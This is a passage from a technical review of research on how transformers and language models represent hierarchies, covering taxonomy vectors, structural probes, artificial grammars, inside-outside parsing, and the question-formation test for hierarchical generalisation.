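Hidden states in this model have 4,096 numbers, so $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, far too many to estimate from a few pairs of names. Each entry is instead calculated from the model itself, as the rate at which one number in $o$ changes when one number in $s$ changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. Each level has its own $W$, so the map from cities to countries differs from the map from countries to regions.

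To find a vector for "part of Japan", they run the map backwards. For each example whose parent is Japan they calculate

$$W^{\dagger}(o - b)$$

where the pseudo-inverse $W^{\dagger}$ keeps only the strongest directions of $W$. They average the results and scale the average to length 1. The vector is the direction at layer 12 that, according to the map, leads to "Japan" at layer 21. The predicted parent of Osaka is the country whose vector has the largest dot product with Osaka's hidden state. The next map up does the same for Japan and Eastern Asia, and the one above it for Eastern Asia and Asia.

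The maps for locations are fitted only to places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested only on places in Asia and Africa. Osaka's parent, for example, has to come from a map fitted to places like Lyon or Lima. This is harder than holding out random cities, because no other Japanese city was used to fit the map.

The method predicts each level separately, so its predictions can contradict each other. With Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly put Cairo in Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa. But it also made combinations that a taxonomy would rule out, putting Leping, a Chinese city, in both India and Eastern Asia, and the dolphin under both fish and Cetacea (whales and their relatives).

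### Reading parents and swapping them

To test whether the vectors affect the output, Sakata and colleagues tried to swap one parent for another. To move Paris from France to Germany, they change the hidden state $h$ of the last token of "Paris" at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\lVert h \rVert\,(v_{\text{Germany}} - v_{\text{France}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. The swap succeeds if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France".

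They compared their vectors with two simpler kinds. One is the average of the hidden states of a parent's children, and the other comes from a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier. The classifier cannot predict a parent it has never seen, so they included some of the test data in its training. The results below show the shares of correct predictions and successful swaps for Llama 3.1 8B.

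| Domain | Correct parent: maps | classifier | average | Successful swap: maps | classifier | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

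These scores cover only relations that each model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test Sakata and colleagues gave it before the experiment. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 90% of the lowest-level locations but only 44% of the lowest-level research topics. This filter makes sense in a study of how a model represents what it knows, although some lucky guesses will have passed it. But the score of 0.52 for research topics means that the method misses nearly half of the relations the model can answer, so the model must represent these in some other way or in other places.

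When Sakata and colleagues used a map from one domain to predict parents in another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but swaps became much less successful and for some pairs of domains almost never worked. They conclude that the domains share some cues for reading a hierarchy, while the features that affect the output are specific to each domain. Some of the accuracy may also come from a resemblance between the hidden states of words that occur in similar texts, such as "Osaka" and "Japan". Any map that roughly preserves similarity would then match them, even if it had captured nothing about parents. Fitting the same kind of map to a relation that isn't hierarchical, such as a country and its currency, would help to separate the two explanations.

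Both scores were highest when the pseudo-inverse kept about 150 to 250 directions, out of 3,072 to 5,120 depending on the model. Sakata and colleagues infer that the hierarchy occupies a small subspace. But the number is hard to interpret, because running a map backwards means dividing by the strength of each direction, which magnifies any noise in the weak ones. Keeping too many directions would lower the scores regardless of how many the hierarchy occupied. Sakata and colleagues also chose the number of directions and the layers by searching for the best average of the two scores. They describe no separate data for this search, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

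### The weaker swaps in Qwen3 14B

Qwen3 14B is the largest of the four models, but its swaps were among the least successful, with 12% working for organisms and 28% for persons. It was nearly as accurate as the other models. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind its answers may not be linear.

Their appendix points to a simpler explanation. The prompt in the main experiments lists several possible parents and tells the model to pick one. They repeated the experiments with plain sentences to complete, such as "Osaka is part of", and the swaps in Qwen3 14B then worked far more often:

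| Domain | Maps, list of options | Maps, plain sentence | Average of children, plain sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Research topics | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Persons | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Organisations | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Organisms | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

So much of the weakness came from the form of the question. With plain sentences, the average of the children also did better than the maps for locations and organisms. Adding an average is a linear change, so the failures in the main experiment are poor evidence that Qwen3 14B represents these hierarchies nonlinearly.

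### What a successful swap proves

The successful swaps show that the model uses these vectors when it names a parent, but not that it uses them to work out what follows from having that parent. The vector for Japan comes from the hidden state of the word "Japan", so adding it to a city's hidden state might make the model more likely to produce that word without changing its other answers about the city. The success criterion can't distinguish this from a real change of category because it only compares the probabilities of two names. In the examples that Sakata and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B, the Indian city of Silvassa became part of Japan and the baseball player Hank Aaron became a soccer player, while LeBron James stayed a basketball player despite an attempt to make him a tennis player. The researchers did not check whether the model would now put Silvassa in Eastern Asia or give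 its currency as the yen, as it should if Silvassa had inherited the properties of its new parent. They also did not check whether unrelated answers, such as the city's population, stayed the same.

### Trees and squared distances

A set of parent-child links need not form a tree in the model's representations, as the dolphin example shows. When Sakata and colleagues plotted their vectors to see the overall arrangement, concepts grouped by subtree, such as Africa or Asia, and often lined up by depth within a subtree. They also compared the shapes of the five domains using a topological method that tracks how clusters merge and loops form as it connects increasingly distant points. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains, but 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary nouns from sources such as film reviews.

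The difference in this comparison could come from how the vectors were processed. The hierarchical vectors had all gone through a backward map and had length 1, whereas the nouns were hidden states taken directly from the model, and the paper mentions no rescaling of them.

A more direct way to look for a tree comes from research on syntax. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) describes as a learned distance between words. The probe consists of a matrix $B$, fitted so that the squared distance between two transformed hidden states approximates the number of links between the two words in a parse tree:

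$$d(u,v) = \lVert B(h_u - h_v)\rVert^2$$

The parse tree here is a dependency tree, which links words directly instead of grouping them into phrases. In "the owl that ate the mice sleeps", "mice" and "sleeps" are next to each other in the text but three links apart in the tree, because the path goes through "ate" and "owl". "Owl" and "sleeps" are one link apart, even though there are four words between them.

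Squared distance suits a tree because it can equal the number of links between two words. Suppose each link adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Two words three links apart then differ by three perpendicular steps, so the squared distance between them is 3 by the Pythagorean theorem. A perfect fit would therefore mean that, after the transformation, each link in the parse tree adds a perpendicular vector, as Park and colleagues predicted for noun categories.

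Distances alone don't show which of two linked words is the parent, so Hewitt and Manning fitted a second probe for depth. The Polar Probe, a later version that *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies to large language models, also recovers the direction and type of each link. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), Hewitt and Manning found syntax in a fairly small subspace in BERT. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses the same approach with 64 dimensions. But *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) reports the objection that such probes do not fully separate syntax from meaning. For example, a probe might place "ate" near "mice" partly because owls eat mice.

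The same technique can measure distances in a taxonomy. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) fits probes to distances between nouns and between verbs in WordNet, as well as to parse trees, and uses randomly generated trees to check for memorisation. *H-Probes* (2026) extends the technique to reasoning, including solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, the best distance probes for two 14-billion-parameter models reached correlations of 0.26 and 0.29 with the true distances, and the depth probes reached 0.49 and 0.52. All four exceeded shuffled baselines, but a correlation of 0.29 explains only about 8% of the variation. The signal was stronger and more uniform when the models had to traverse artificial trees.

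### A parent at the average of its children

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the perpendicular arrangement, in a study of 25 vision models and 19 language models. The concepts are classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and their hierarchy comes from WordNet. On average, the cosine was 0.72 between child and parent, 0.00 between the parent and the child-minus-parent vector, and −0.30 between the child-minus-parent vectors of two siblings. The pattern held in every layer.

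Shang and colleagues interpret the −0.30 as siblings moving apart so that the model can tell them apart. But simple averaging could produce the same number. They represent each class by the average of its members, without specifying whether the members of "mammal" include those of "dog" and "cat". Suppose that they do, and that the parent is the plain average of $k$ children. The children's departures from the parent, $d_1, \dots, d_k$, then add up to zero, so

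$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} d_i \cdot d_j$$

If the departures of the $k$ children all have the same length, the average cosine between two of them must be $-1/(k-1)$, whatever the model has learned. This is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five. The 0.00 also follows from averaging, as it did in Gemma. Even if "mammal" has its own pictures, they show particular mammals, so their average should lie near the average of the kinds of mammal.

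As a control, Shang and colleagues replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept. This changed the 0.00 to −0.71, the value arithmetic gives for two unrelated vectors of equal length, and the −0.30 to 0.73. This control does not test whether averaging explains the original results. A better one would use the average of four or five unrelated classes as the parent. The 0.00 and the −0.30 should then reappear, but the cosine between child and parent would be about 0.5 instead of 0.72. Only that difference would reflect something learned, which is that sibling classes resemble one another.

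Their comparison between models is more informative. After rotating one model's vectors to fit another's, they measured how closely the direction from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, matched in the two models. The average cosine was 0.91 between language models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model, so the arrangement of concepts is not specific to one model. This result covers pairs of concepts in general, not parents and children specifically.

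### Attributes and lattices

None of these arrangements suits a concept with two parents, such as WordNet's dog, which falls under both canine and domestic animal. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a structure that allows more than one parent. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its vector lies beyond the threshold along that direction. A concept is the region where several attributes hold. Bird might require flying, feathers and laying eggs, and eagle might add hunting, so eagle's region lies inside bird's.

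Any two concepts in a lattice have a join, the most specific concept above both, and a meet, the most general concept below both. For canine and domestic animal, the join is animal and the meet is dog. Xiong proves that directions with thresholds always produce a lattice, but the proof applies to any table of objects and attributes, even a random one. The existence of a lattice, like that of the simplices in Gemma, is therefore not evidence about the model, and only a match with WordNet can provide such evidence.

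For the test, Xiong took hidden states from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o listed the attributes and labelled which objects had them. The directions recovered these attributes with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 69.7 to 83.2 out of 100, compared with 45.0 to 50.1 for random directions. Xiong then predicted which concepts fall under which by checking whether the supposed child had the supposed parent's prominent attributes. These predictions had F1 scores of 57.1 to 77.1. They beat a simple-average baseline in every case except Mistral on plants, where the baseline scored 60.5 and Xiong's method scored 57.1.

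The evidence for joins and meets is weaker. The method ranked the correct WordNet answers higher than the baselines did, and its joins look plausible. For dog and wolf, the top joins are "predator", "animal" and "canine". But the meets for the same pair include "terrier" and "beagle", which are not wolves, and the meets for horse and zebra include "pony", which is not a zebra. These words are similar to one or both members of the pair, but they are not below both in the hierarchy.

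The scoring formula may be part of the problem. Xiong defines a meet as having every attribute that either concept has, but the formula takes the lower of the two concepts' values for each attribute. The result keeps only the attributes they share, so it describes something more general than either concept.

Xiong sampled pairs of concepts that share at least one descendant. In a tree, two different concepts can share a descendant only if one is above the other, as animal is above bird, so pairs like this can't distinguish a lattice from a tree. Pairs such as canine and domestic animal can, but they are probably a small minority of the sample, because so few noun synsets in WordNet have more than one parent.

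## Transformers trained on text from a known grammar

An artificial grammar gives researchers the true tree behind every sentence, and it also determines the best possible prediction of the next word. In the small owl grammar described earlier, a sentence that starts with "the owl" continues with "sleeps" with probability 0.7 and with "that" with probability 0.3. The best a model can do is predict exactly these probabilities. Its loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, then averages 0.61. A model that reaches this loss has found everything in the text that helps with this prediction, so a higher loss means that the model has missed something.

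### The inside computation on four words

The classical way to get from a grammar to the best prediction is the inside-outside algorithm, which Baker introduced in 1979. Its first half, the inside computation, finds the probability that each hidden symbol would produce each stretch of the sentence. Take "fruit flies like bananas", which means either that certain insects enjoy bananas or that fruit travels through the air the way bananas do. The following grammar allows both readings, with VP for verb phrase, PP for prepositional phrase, V for verb and P for preposition:

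```
S  → NP VP  1
NP → NP NP  0.2    NP → fruit  0.3    NP → flies  0.2    NP → bananas  0.3
VP → V NP   0.6    VP → V PP   0.4
PP → P NP   1
V  → flies  0.5    V → like    0.5
P  → like   1
```

Let $\alpha(A, i, j)$ be the probability that symbol $A$ produces words $i$ to $j$. For single words it comes straight from the rules. For longer stretches, one adds up all the rules that could apply and all the places where the stretch could split in two:

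$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{A \to B\,C}\ \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(A \to B\,C)\;\alpha(B,i,k)\;\alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

Each entry uses only entries for shorter stretches, so the table fills up from single words to the whole sentence.

| Stretch | Symbols that can produce it |
|---|---|
| fruit | NP 0.3 |
| flies | NP 0.2, V 0.5 |
| like | V 0.5, P 1 |
| bananas | NP 0.3 |
| fruit flies | NP 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012 |
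| like bananas | VP 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, PP 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |
| flies like bananas | VP 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, S 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 |
| fruit flies like bananas | S 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.012 × 0.09 = 0.01908 |

The last line adds the probabilities of the two readings. The reading in which the fruit is flying contributes 0.018 of the 0.01908, or 94%, because the grammar doesn't encode whether fruit can fly.

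The table also includes "flies like bananas" as a complete sentence, although no rule allows a sentence to follow "fruit". The outside computation, the second half of the algorithm, corrects such errors by working down from the whole sentence and calculating how well each symbol fits its surroundings. Suppose the third word is missing, as in "fruit flies ___ bananas". The surrounding words and the rules that connect them have a probability of 0.018 if the gap is a preposition, 0.0054 if it is a noun phrase and 0.00216 if it is a verb. Multiplying these by the probability of each word under each symbol gives 78% for "like" and 9% for "flies", with the rest split evenly between "fruit" and "bananas".

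A transformer that worked this way would have to store something equivalent to the table. A four-word sentence has ten stretches and the grammar has six symbols, so the table has 60 entries, 12 of which are above zero in this case. A 20-word sentence has 210 stretches but about 1.8 billion binary trees, so the table is far smaller than a list of trees.

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that this algorithm gives the best possible predictions of masked words, which BERT is trained to predict, if the text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar. They also designed a transformer in which each layer fills in the entries for stretches of text one word longer than those in the previous layer, so it needs about as many layers as the sentence has words.

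The experiments on trained models began with Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), who used grammars that produce sentences hundreds of tokens long, in which short stretches are ambiguous. GPT-style models learned these grammars accurately. Allen-Zhu and Li looked in the hidden states for phrase boundaries and for the symbols above each token, and found attention patterns that resembled the steps of filling in such a table. They examined only finished models, so they did not show how the models had learned to do this or how the layers divided the work.

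### From local patterns to a summary

*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied what different layers do. Standard transformers trained to predict the next token of text from probabilistic context-free grammars closely matched the true probabilities. Probes of their hidden states found information that classical parsing algorithms use. Early layers accumulated local patterns, and later layers combined these into a compact summary of the text so far, which the model used to predict the next token.

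They also designed a transformer that parses binary grammars using a number of layers that grows logarithmically with sequence length. For a balanced tree over 16 tokens, for example, four rounds of joining neighbours are enough, whereas Zhao and colleagues' design would need about 16 layers. The trained models' predictions and internal representations closely resembled those of this design.

But Parley (2026) points out in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* that these experiments used a fixed tree shape. If the first two tokens always form a phrase, and so do the next two, a model can learn from position alone which tokens belong together. It still has to work out which symbol each phrase came from. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) even call parsing unnecessary in this setting in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth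 context-free languages from local statistics*. The study by Zhou and colleagues is therefore good evidence that transformers combine hidden symbols layer by layer, but weaker evidence that they work out the tree's structure.

Finding the tree is also harder in principle. According to *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide for every context-free language whether a sequence of any length is grammatical. Repeating some layers about $\log n$ times for a sequence of $n$ tokens is enough, but the proof also adds on the order of $n^6$ blank tokens as working space. For 20 tokens, that is 64 million, ignoring constant factors. A trained model of ordinary size can therefore at best approximate the algorithm, or carry it out for sentences of limited length and depth.

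### Removing the hierarchy level by level

In an earlier study with fixed trees, *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what a trained model had learned from the trees. They generated sequences of 16 tokens from a binary tree with four levels and four possible symbols, and could filter the hierarchy from the top. With a filter at level 2, for example, the four symbols at that level are independent of one another given the root. Each symbol keeps the same probability given the root and still generates its own four tokens in the normal way. Correlations within each block of four tokens therefore remain, but different blocks are correlated only through the root.

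Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared the transformer with belief propagation, an exact algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree and does for these data what the inside and outside computations do for a grammar. They also ran belief propagation with a wrong assumption, treating full data as if they were filtered. A transformer trained on filtered sequences and tested on full ones made the same predictions as belief propagation with that wrong assumption. This result is more informative than high accuracy on familiar data, because many different methods can predict accurately, but few would also make the same errors.

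During training on masked tokens, the model's accuracy rose in steps as it learned correlations within small blocks of tokens before those across larger ones. Attention patterns and probes also reflected the levels of the tree, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues proved that a transformer with one transformer block per level can carry out belief propagation exactly. It is less certain that the trained models do so. Garnier-Brun and colleagues concluded in the 2024 version of their paper that the models implement the algorithm, but in the version published in 2025 they say only that the models can approximate it.

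### When the shape of the tree varies

Parley used a grammar whose trees vary in shape. It has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and each symbol is equally likely to expand into two or three others. Sentences therefore have 8 to 27 tokens, their trees can take 1,872 shapes, and a token's position no longer determines which tokens it forms a phrase with. If a sentence ends in the tokens a, b and c, all three may form one phrase, or b and c may form a phrase while a belongs to the previous one.

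The models had to predict the last token of a sentence from all the others. Parley tested them on sentences in which every symbol expands into three. Only about one in 8,000 training sentences has this shape, and the grammar can generate more than $10^{16}$ such sentences, so a model can't succeed by memorising them.

The loss fell in steps, and Parley calculated the height of each step from the grammar. Each loss corresponds to a number of equally likely candidates for the last token. Parley's formulas give about 3.4 candidates for a model that looks at the two preceding tokens without knowing how they group, 2 for one that knows that the last three tokens form a phrase, 1.4 for one that also uses the next level up, and 1.3 for one that uses the whole tree. Models with six or more layers reached 1.3.

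At each step, probes could read another hidden symbol that the model needed for that step. They could not read that symbol in earlier checkpoints, which serve as a control because a probe that did the parsing itself would have succeeded there too. In both 6-layer and 12-layer models, the symbol highest in the tree became readable around the middle layer. Parley also trained probes to predict the last token from each layer, and their predictions kept improving through the second half of the network. One would expect this order if the first half does the inside computation and the second half does the outside computation.

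Models that Parley trained on a fixed tree did not have these two halves. A three-layer network could make the best prediction for one level of rules after its first layer, two after its second and all three after its third. Three layers were not enough for varying trees, even with wider layers and long training, and Parley conjectures that the minimum is four. A steady progression from local to global through the whole network may therefore be specific to fixed trees, since the most abstract symbols are in the middle layers when the model also has to find the tree.

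Parley's account of the two halves relies on probes, without interventions on the hidden states. The loss is better evidence that the models use the tree, because no model can reach the lowest step without information from all the tree's levels. But the loss doesn't show how the models store this information, and computations other than inside-outside could give the same predictions.

### One cause for three mechanisms?

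If hierarchical text leads transformers to represent a hierarchy, it might also explain other things that researchers have found inside them. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, argue this for three mechanisms that others had discovered separately:

- Induction heads are attention heads, the parts of a layer that look back at earlier tokens, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it there.
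- Function vectors condense a task that a prompt demonstrates with examples, such as naming a country's capital. Adding one to a prompt without examples makes the model more likely to perform the task.
- The Hydra effect is a form of self-repair, in which later layers compensate when a researcher disables an earlier one.

Rohweder and colleagues trained two copies of a 16-layer transformer with 17 million parameters. They trained one on text from a grammar that nests sentences inside paragraphs, sections and documents, and the other on control text in which each token depends only on a few tokens before it. Both texts contain a few very common words and many rare ones, as natural language does.

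The model trained on the control text developed none of the three mechanisms. In the other model, induction heads and function vectors appeared after about 6,000 training steps, and the Hydra effect also developed. Structural probes, which estimate distances in the parse tree, recovered about 90% of its links in layers 5 to 10. Rohweder and colleagues compared these results with checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model trained on real text. Its induction heads developed along a similar curve, and its Hydra effect also ended up concentrated in the middle layers.

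However, the control text lacks long-range dependencies as well as a hierarchy. Each token depends only on the few before it, so a model can't improve its predictions by looking further back or learning to copy from earlier text. Text with topics or repeated passages but no nesting would be a fairer control. The comparison with OLMo-1B can't replace such a control, because real text combines nesting, topics and repetition.

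The theoretical argument has a similar gap. It says that if a hidden variable $Z$ affects distant parts of a text, the best prediction is

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_Z P(Z \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid Z)$$

so a model has to recover $Z$ from earlier text and reuse it. A single variable such as the topic of a document would satisfy this, with no levels below it. The derivation of the Hydra effect also assumes that training tends to spread information about $Z$ over several components, which Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge is unproven for transformers. They claim only that hierarchy is sufficient for the three mechanisms, not that it is necessary, and they cite earlier work in which induction heads arose from data without a hierarchy. Their results thus support long-range structure as a common cause, with hierarchy as one example of it.

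### Separate factors instead of a tree

Hidden structure in text need not be a tree. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated text from five small random processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emits a hidden symbol, and each of the 432 possible combinations appears as a single token. The tokens carry no labels showing that token 347, for example, stands for five separate symbols.

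A model could represent the five processes jointly or separately. Each process has a three-dimensional state, so a joint representation needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, with one subtracted because probabilities must add up to 1. For the same reason, separate representations need two dimensions each, or ten altogether. In the trained transformers, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, while a joint representation would have needed 135 to account for the same share. Each process also had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others.

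This result doesn't contradict the evidence for trees. The transformers also kept the factors separate when Shai and colleagues arranged them in a chain, with each factor depending on those above it, and their theory allows for hierarchies. The theory does require that a model can update its belief about each factor separately once it has seen the token.

Ambiguous sentences break this condition. In "fruit flies like bananas", "flies" has a 94% probability of being a verb and "like" has a 94% probability of being a preposition, but the two always occur together. A model that stored only the two separate probabilities would give 5% to "flies" and "like" both being verbs, and another 5% to "flies" being a noun and "like" a preposition, although the grammar allows neither. The two accounts therefore differ on such sentences, because a model that computes the inside table must represent which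 symbols occur together, while a purely factored model would lose this information and predict worse.

Shai and colleagues tested a comparable case by replacing some tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs about the factors depend on each other. The transformers first used about ten dimensions, even though this made their predictions worse, and later used more when the noise was higher. If the same happens with grammars, a transformer would first guess each hidden symbol separately and then learn which guesses belong together. Each account could then be right about a different stage of training.

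The accounts also make different predictions about taxonomies, although both are consistent with right angles between concept vectors, so measuring angles can't distinguish them. Independent factors, such as whether a noun is plural and whether it names an animal, can each vary whatever the value of the other. But the contrast between bird and fish applies only to animals. If a model represents a taxonomy, its hidden states for plants should vary little along that contrast, whereas independent factors would vary as much for plants as for anything else. Comparing the variation inside and outside a branch of the taxonomy could therefore distinguish the accounts.

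### Natural language without a true grammar

These experiments establish that ordinary transformers can learn to use a hidden tree from flat, unlabelled text. They also suggest which layers of a language model to examine for similar structure. Parley notes that in real models, too, early layers tend to hold local information, deeper layers hold more abstract information, and the last layers gradually refine the prediction. This similarity is encouraging, but a model's layers could differ in these ways without computing anything like an inside table.

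The argument from the loss does not apply to English, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for English, so nobody can say that a model has reached it and must therefore have found the tree. Zhao and colleagues came closer to real language by generating sentences from a grammar of English, but their grammar still leaves out what the words mean. An English speaker reads "fruit flies" in "fruit flies like bananas" as insects because of what fruit and bananas are like, and a language model could do the same from word associations, without comparing two trees. Such associations often favour the same continuation as the correct parse. Evidence that a language model relies on the tree therefore has to come from sentences in which the tree and a simpler rule predict different words.

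## The question-formation test

English yes–no questions provide such sentences. To turn "The boy who has eaten is happy" into a question, a speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Is the boy who has eaten happy?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on "who has eaten" being part of the subject. A simpler linear rule, which uses only word order, moves the first auxiliary and gives "Has the boy who eaten is happy?"

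The two rules produce the same question for many sentences. "The boy is happy" has only one auxiliary, and in "The boy is holding a dog that has eaten" the main auxiliary is also the first. A model that learns only from questions like these has no direct evidence for one rule over the other, so its answer for the boy who has eaten shows which rule it defaults to. The example comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear the questions that would distinguish the two rules but still learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an inborn preference for it. Other linguists dispute how rare those questions are.

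### Recurrent networks with and without trees

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, supplied the dataset that most later studies use. A small context-free grammar with 75 words generates sentences such as "my walrus does move". In half of the 100,000 training examples, the model has to form a question, and all of these examples fit both rules. In the other half, it only has to copy a sentence. Some of the copied sentences have a relative clause on the subject, so the model has seen the type of sentence used in the test.

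The 10,000 test questions all have such a clause. Models are usually scored on the share of questions they start with the right auxiliary, because the networks made many unrelated errors later in the sentence. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. In a second task, the model changes "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. The verb should agree with "zebra", but a linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks".

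McCoy and colleagues tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. They also tested variants that combine words in the order of a parse tree, and trained 100 copies of each network. The table gives median scores for one type of network, the GRU.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Word by word, with brackets marking the phrases | 0.35 | 0.00 |
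| Tree-shaped, wrong trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree-shaped, correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The tree-shaped network could have given other answers, because it learned the linear rule perfectly from questions that fitted only that rule. Two word-by-word networks with attention also tended to follow the hierarchical rule for questions, with medians of 0.78 and 0.64, but both scored zero on tense. Of these networks, none of which was a transformer, only those with correct trees built in tended to follow the hierarchical rule in both tasks.

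### Training long after the training data are solved

Two studies in 2021 and 2022 reported that transformers prefer the linear rule too. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that those studies had stopped training too early. They trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten random seeds per depth. (The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.)

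The earlier studies had stopped when accuracy on familiar sentence types levelled off. At that point, the average score on questions at the best depth was below 40%, but by the end of training it was nearly 90%. On tense, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after "grokking", in which a network suddenly succeeds on new examples long after it has mastered its training data.

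Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. But Murty and colleagues counted a run as successful if its score passed 80% at any point, and later work showed that scores can fall afterward.

### Which training objective leads to the hierarchical rule

Murty and colleagues had also changed the training objective. Earlier models were trained only to produce the output, but theirs also learned to predict the words of the sentence to be transformed. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters by comparing five objectives on English and German question formation, tense, passive sentences and simple verb agreement, with five seeds each.

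Training the model to predict every word was the only objective that gave high scores on all five tasks. It averaged about 76% on English questions and on tense. The other four objectives were producing the output with a separate encoder and decoder, producing it with a single decoder, choosing the right auxiliary from a list, and filling in gaps. Ahuja and colleagues varied the depth, width and number of attention heads for these four on English questions, and the best average was 60%, from a 12-layer single decoder. Its objective differed from predicting every word only in that the model didn't have to predict the input. Three of its five seeds scored 100%, so predicting the input helps but isn't necessary.

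A plausible reason is that copying a sentence requires no grammar, but predicting its words the first time does. After "my walruses who the newt does see", a model can rule out "does" as the next word only if it links the coming verb to "walruses".

### Two rules inside one model

Ahuja and colleagues then looked for both rules inside a single model by switching off attention heads without changing the weights. They used a model that scored 30% on the test questions after 15,000 training steps. When they used 1% of the test questions to help choose which heads to switch off, the remaining network scored 100%. When they chose heads so that the network would do well on the training data and badly on the test questions, it scored 0% on the test but still answered familiar questions perfectly.

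Controls show that the search's results depend on what a model has learned. They were needed because a search over 48 heads might assemble a rule that the model never used. The search failed in networks with random weights. More convincingly, in models whose training data included 10,000 questions that fitted only the hierarchical rule, it found no subnetwork that followed the linear rule. When the extra questions fitted only the linear rule, it found no subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and also handled familiar questions.

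With ambiguous data, both networks persisted to the end of training, even in models whose answers had become mostly hierarchical. Structural grokking may therefore change which rule dominates rather than replace one rule with another. This doesn't describe models with one head per layer, which averaged about 70% on the test even though the search found neither rule in them.

### The hierarchical grammar as the simpler explanation

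Why should the hierarchical rule win at all? Ahuja and colleagues propose that it belongs to the simpler grammar for the data as a whole. They use Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a grammar $G$ given the data $D$ depends on a prior, which is higher for simpler grammars, and a likelihood, which measures fit:

$$P(G \mid D) \propto P(G)\,P(D \mid G)$$

The comparison is between a context-free grammar, in which verbs agree with their subjects, and a regular grammar, in which verbs agree with the nearest noun. Each rule of a regular grammar produces one word and the symbol to expand next. The grammar cannot build a noun phrase and then return to where it left off, so it needs separate noun-phrase rules before and after the verb.

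Suppose noun phrases need four rules, each with a prior probability of 1/100. The context-free grammar has them once, for a prior of $10^{-8}$, and the regular grammar has them twice, for $10^{-16}$. Now take ten sentences in which two subjects and eight objects contain a prepositional phrase. The regular grammar can give such phrases a probability of 0.2 in subjects and 0.8 in objects, but the context-free grammar has to use 0.5 for both:

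$$\text{regular: } (0.2^2 \times 0.8^8)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-5} \qquad \text{context-free: } 0.5^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The regular grammar fits the data about 47 times better, but its prior probability is 100 million times lower. The context-free grammar is therefore about two million times more probable.

Ahuja and colleagues did this calculation for the agreement task, using one dataset of 120 sentence types and another of 12. A sentence type is a sequence of word categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. They included two extreme grammars for comparison. The figures are natural logarithms, and the grammar with the total closest to zero is the best.

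| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of all the sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
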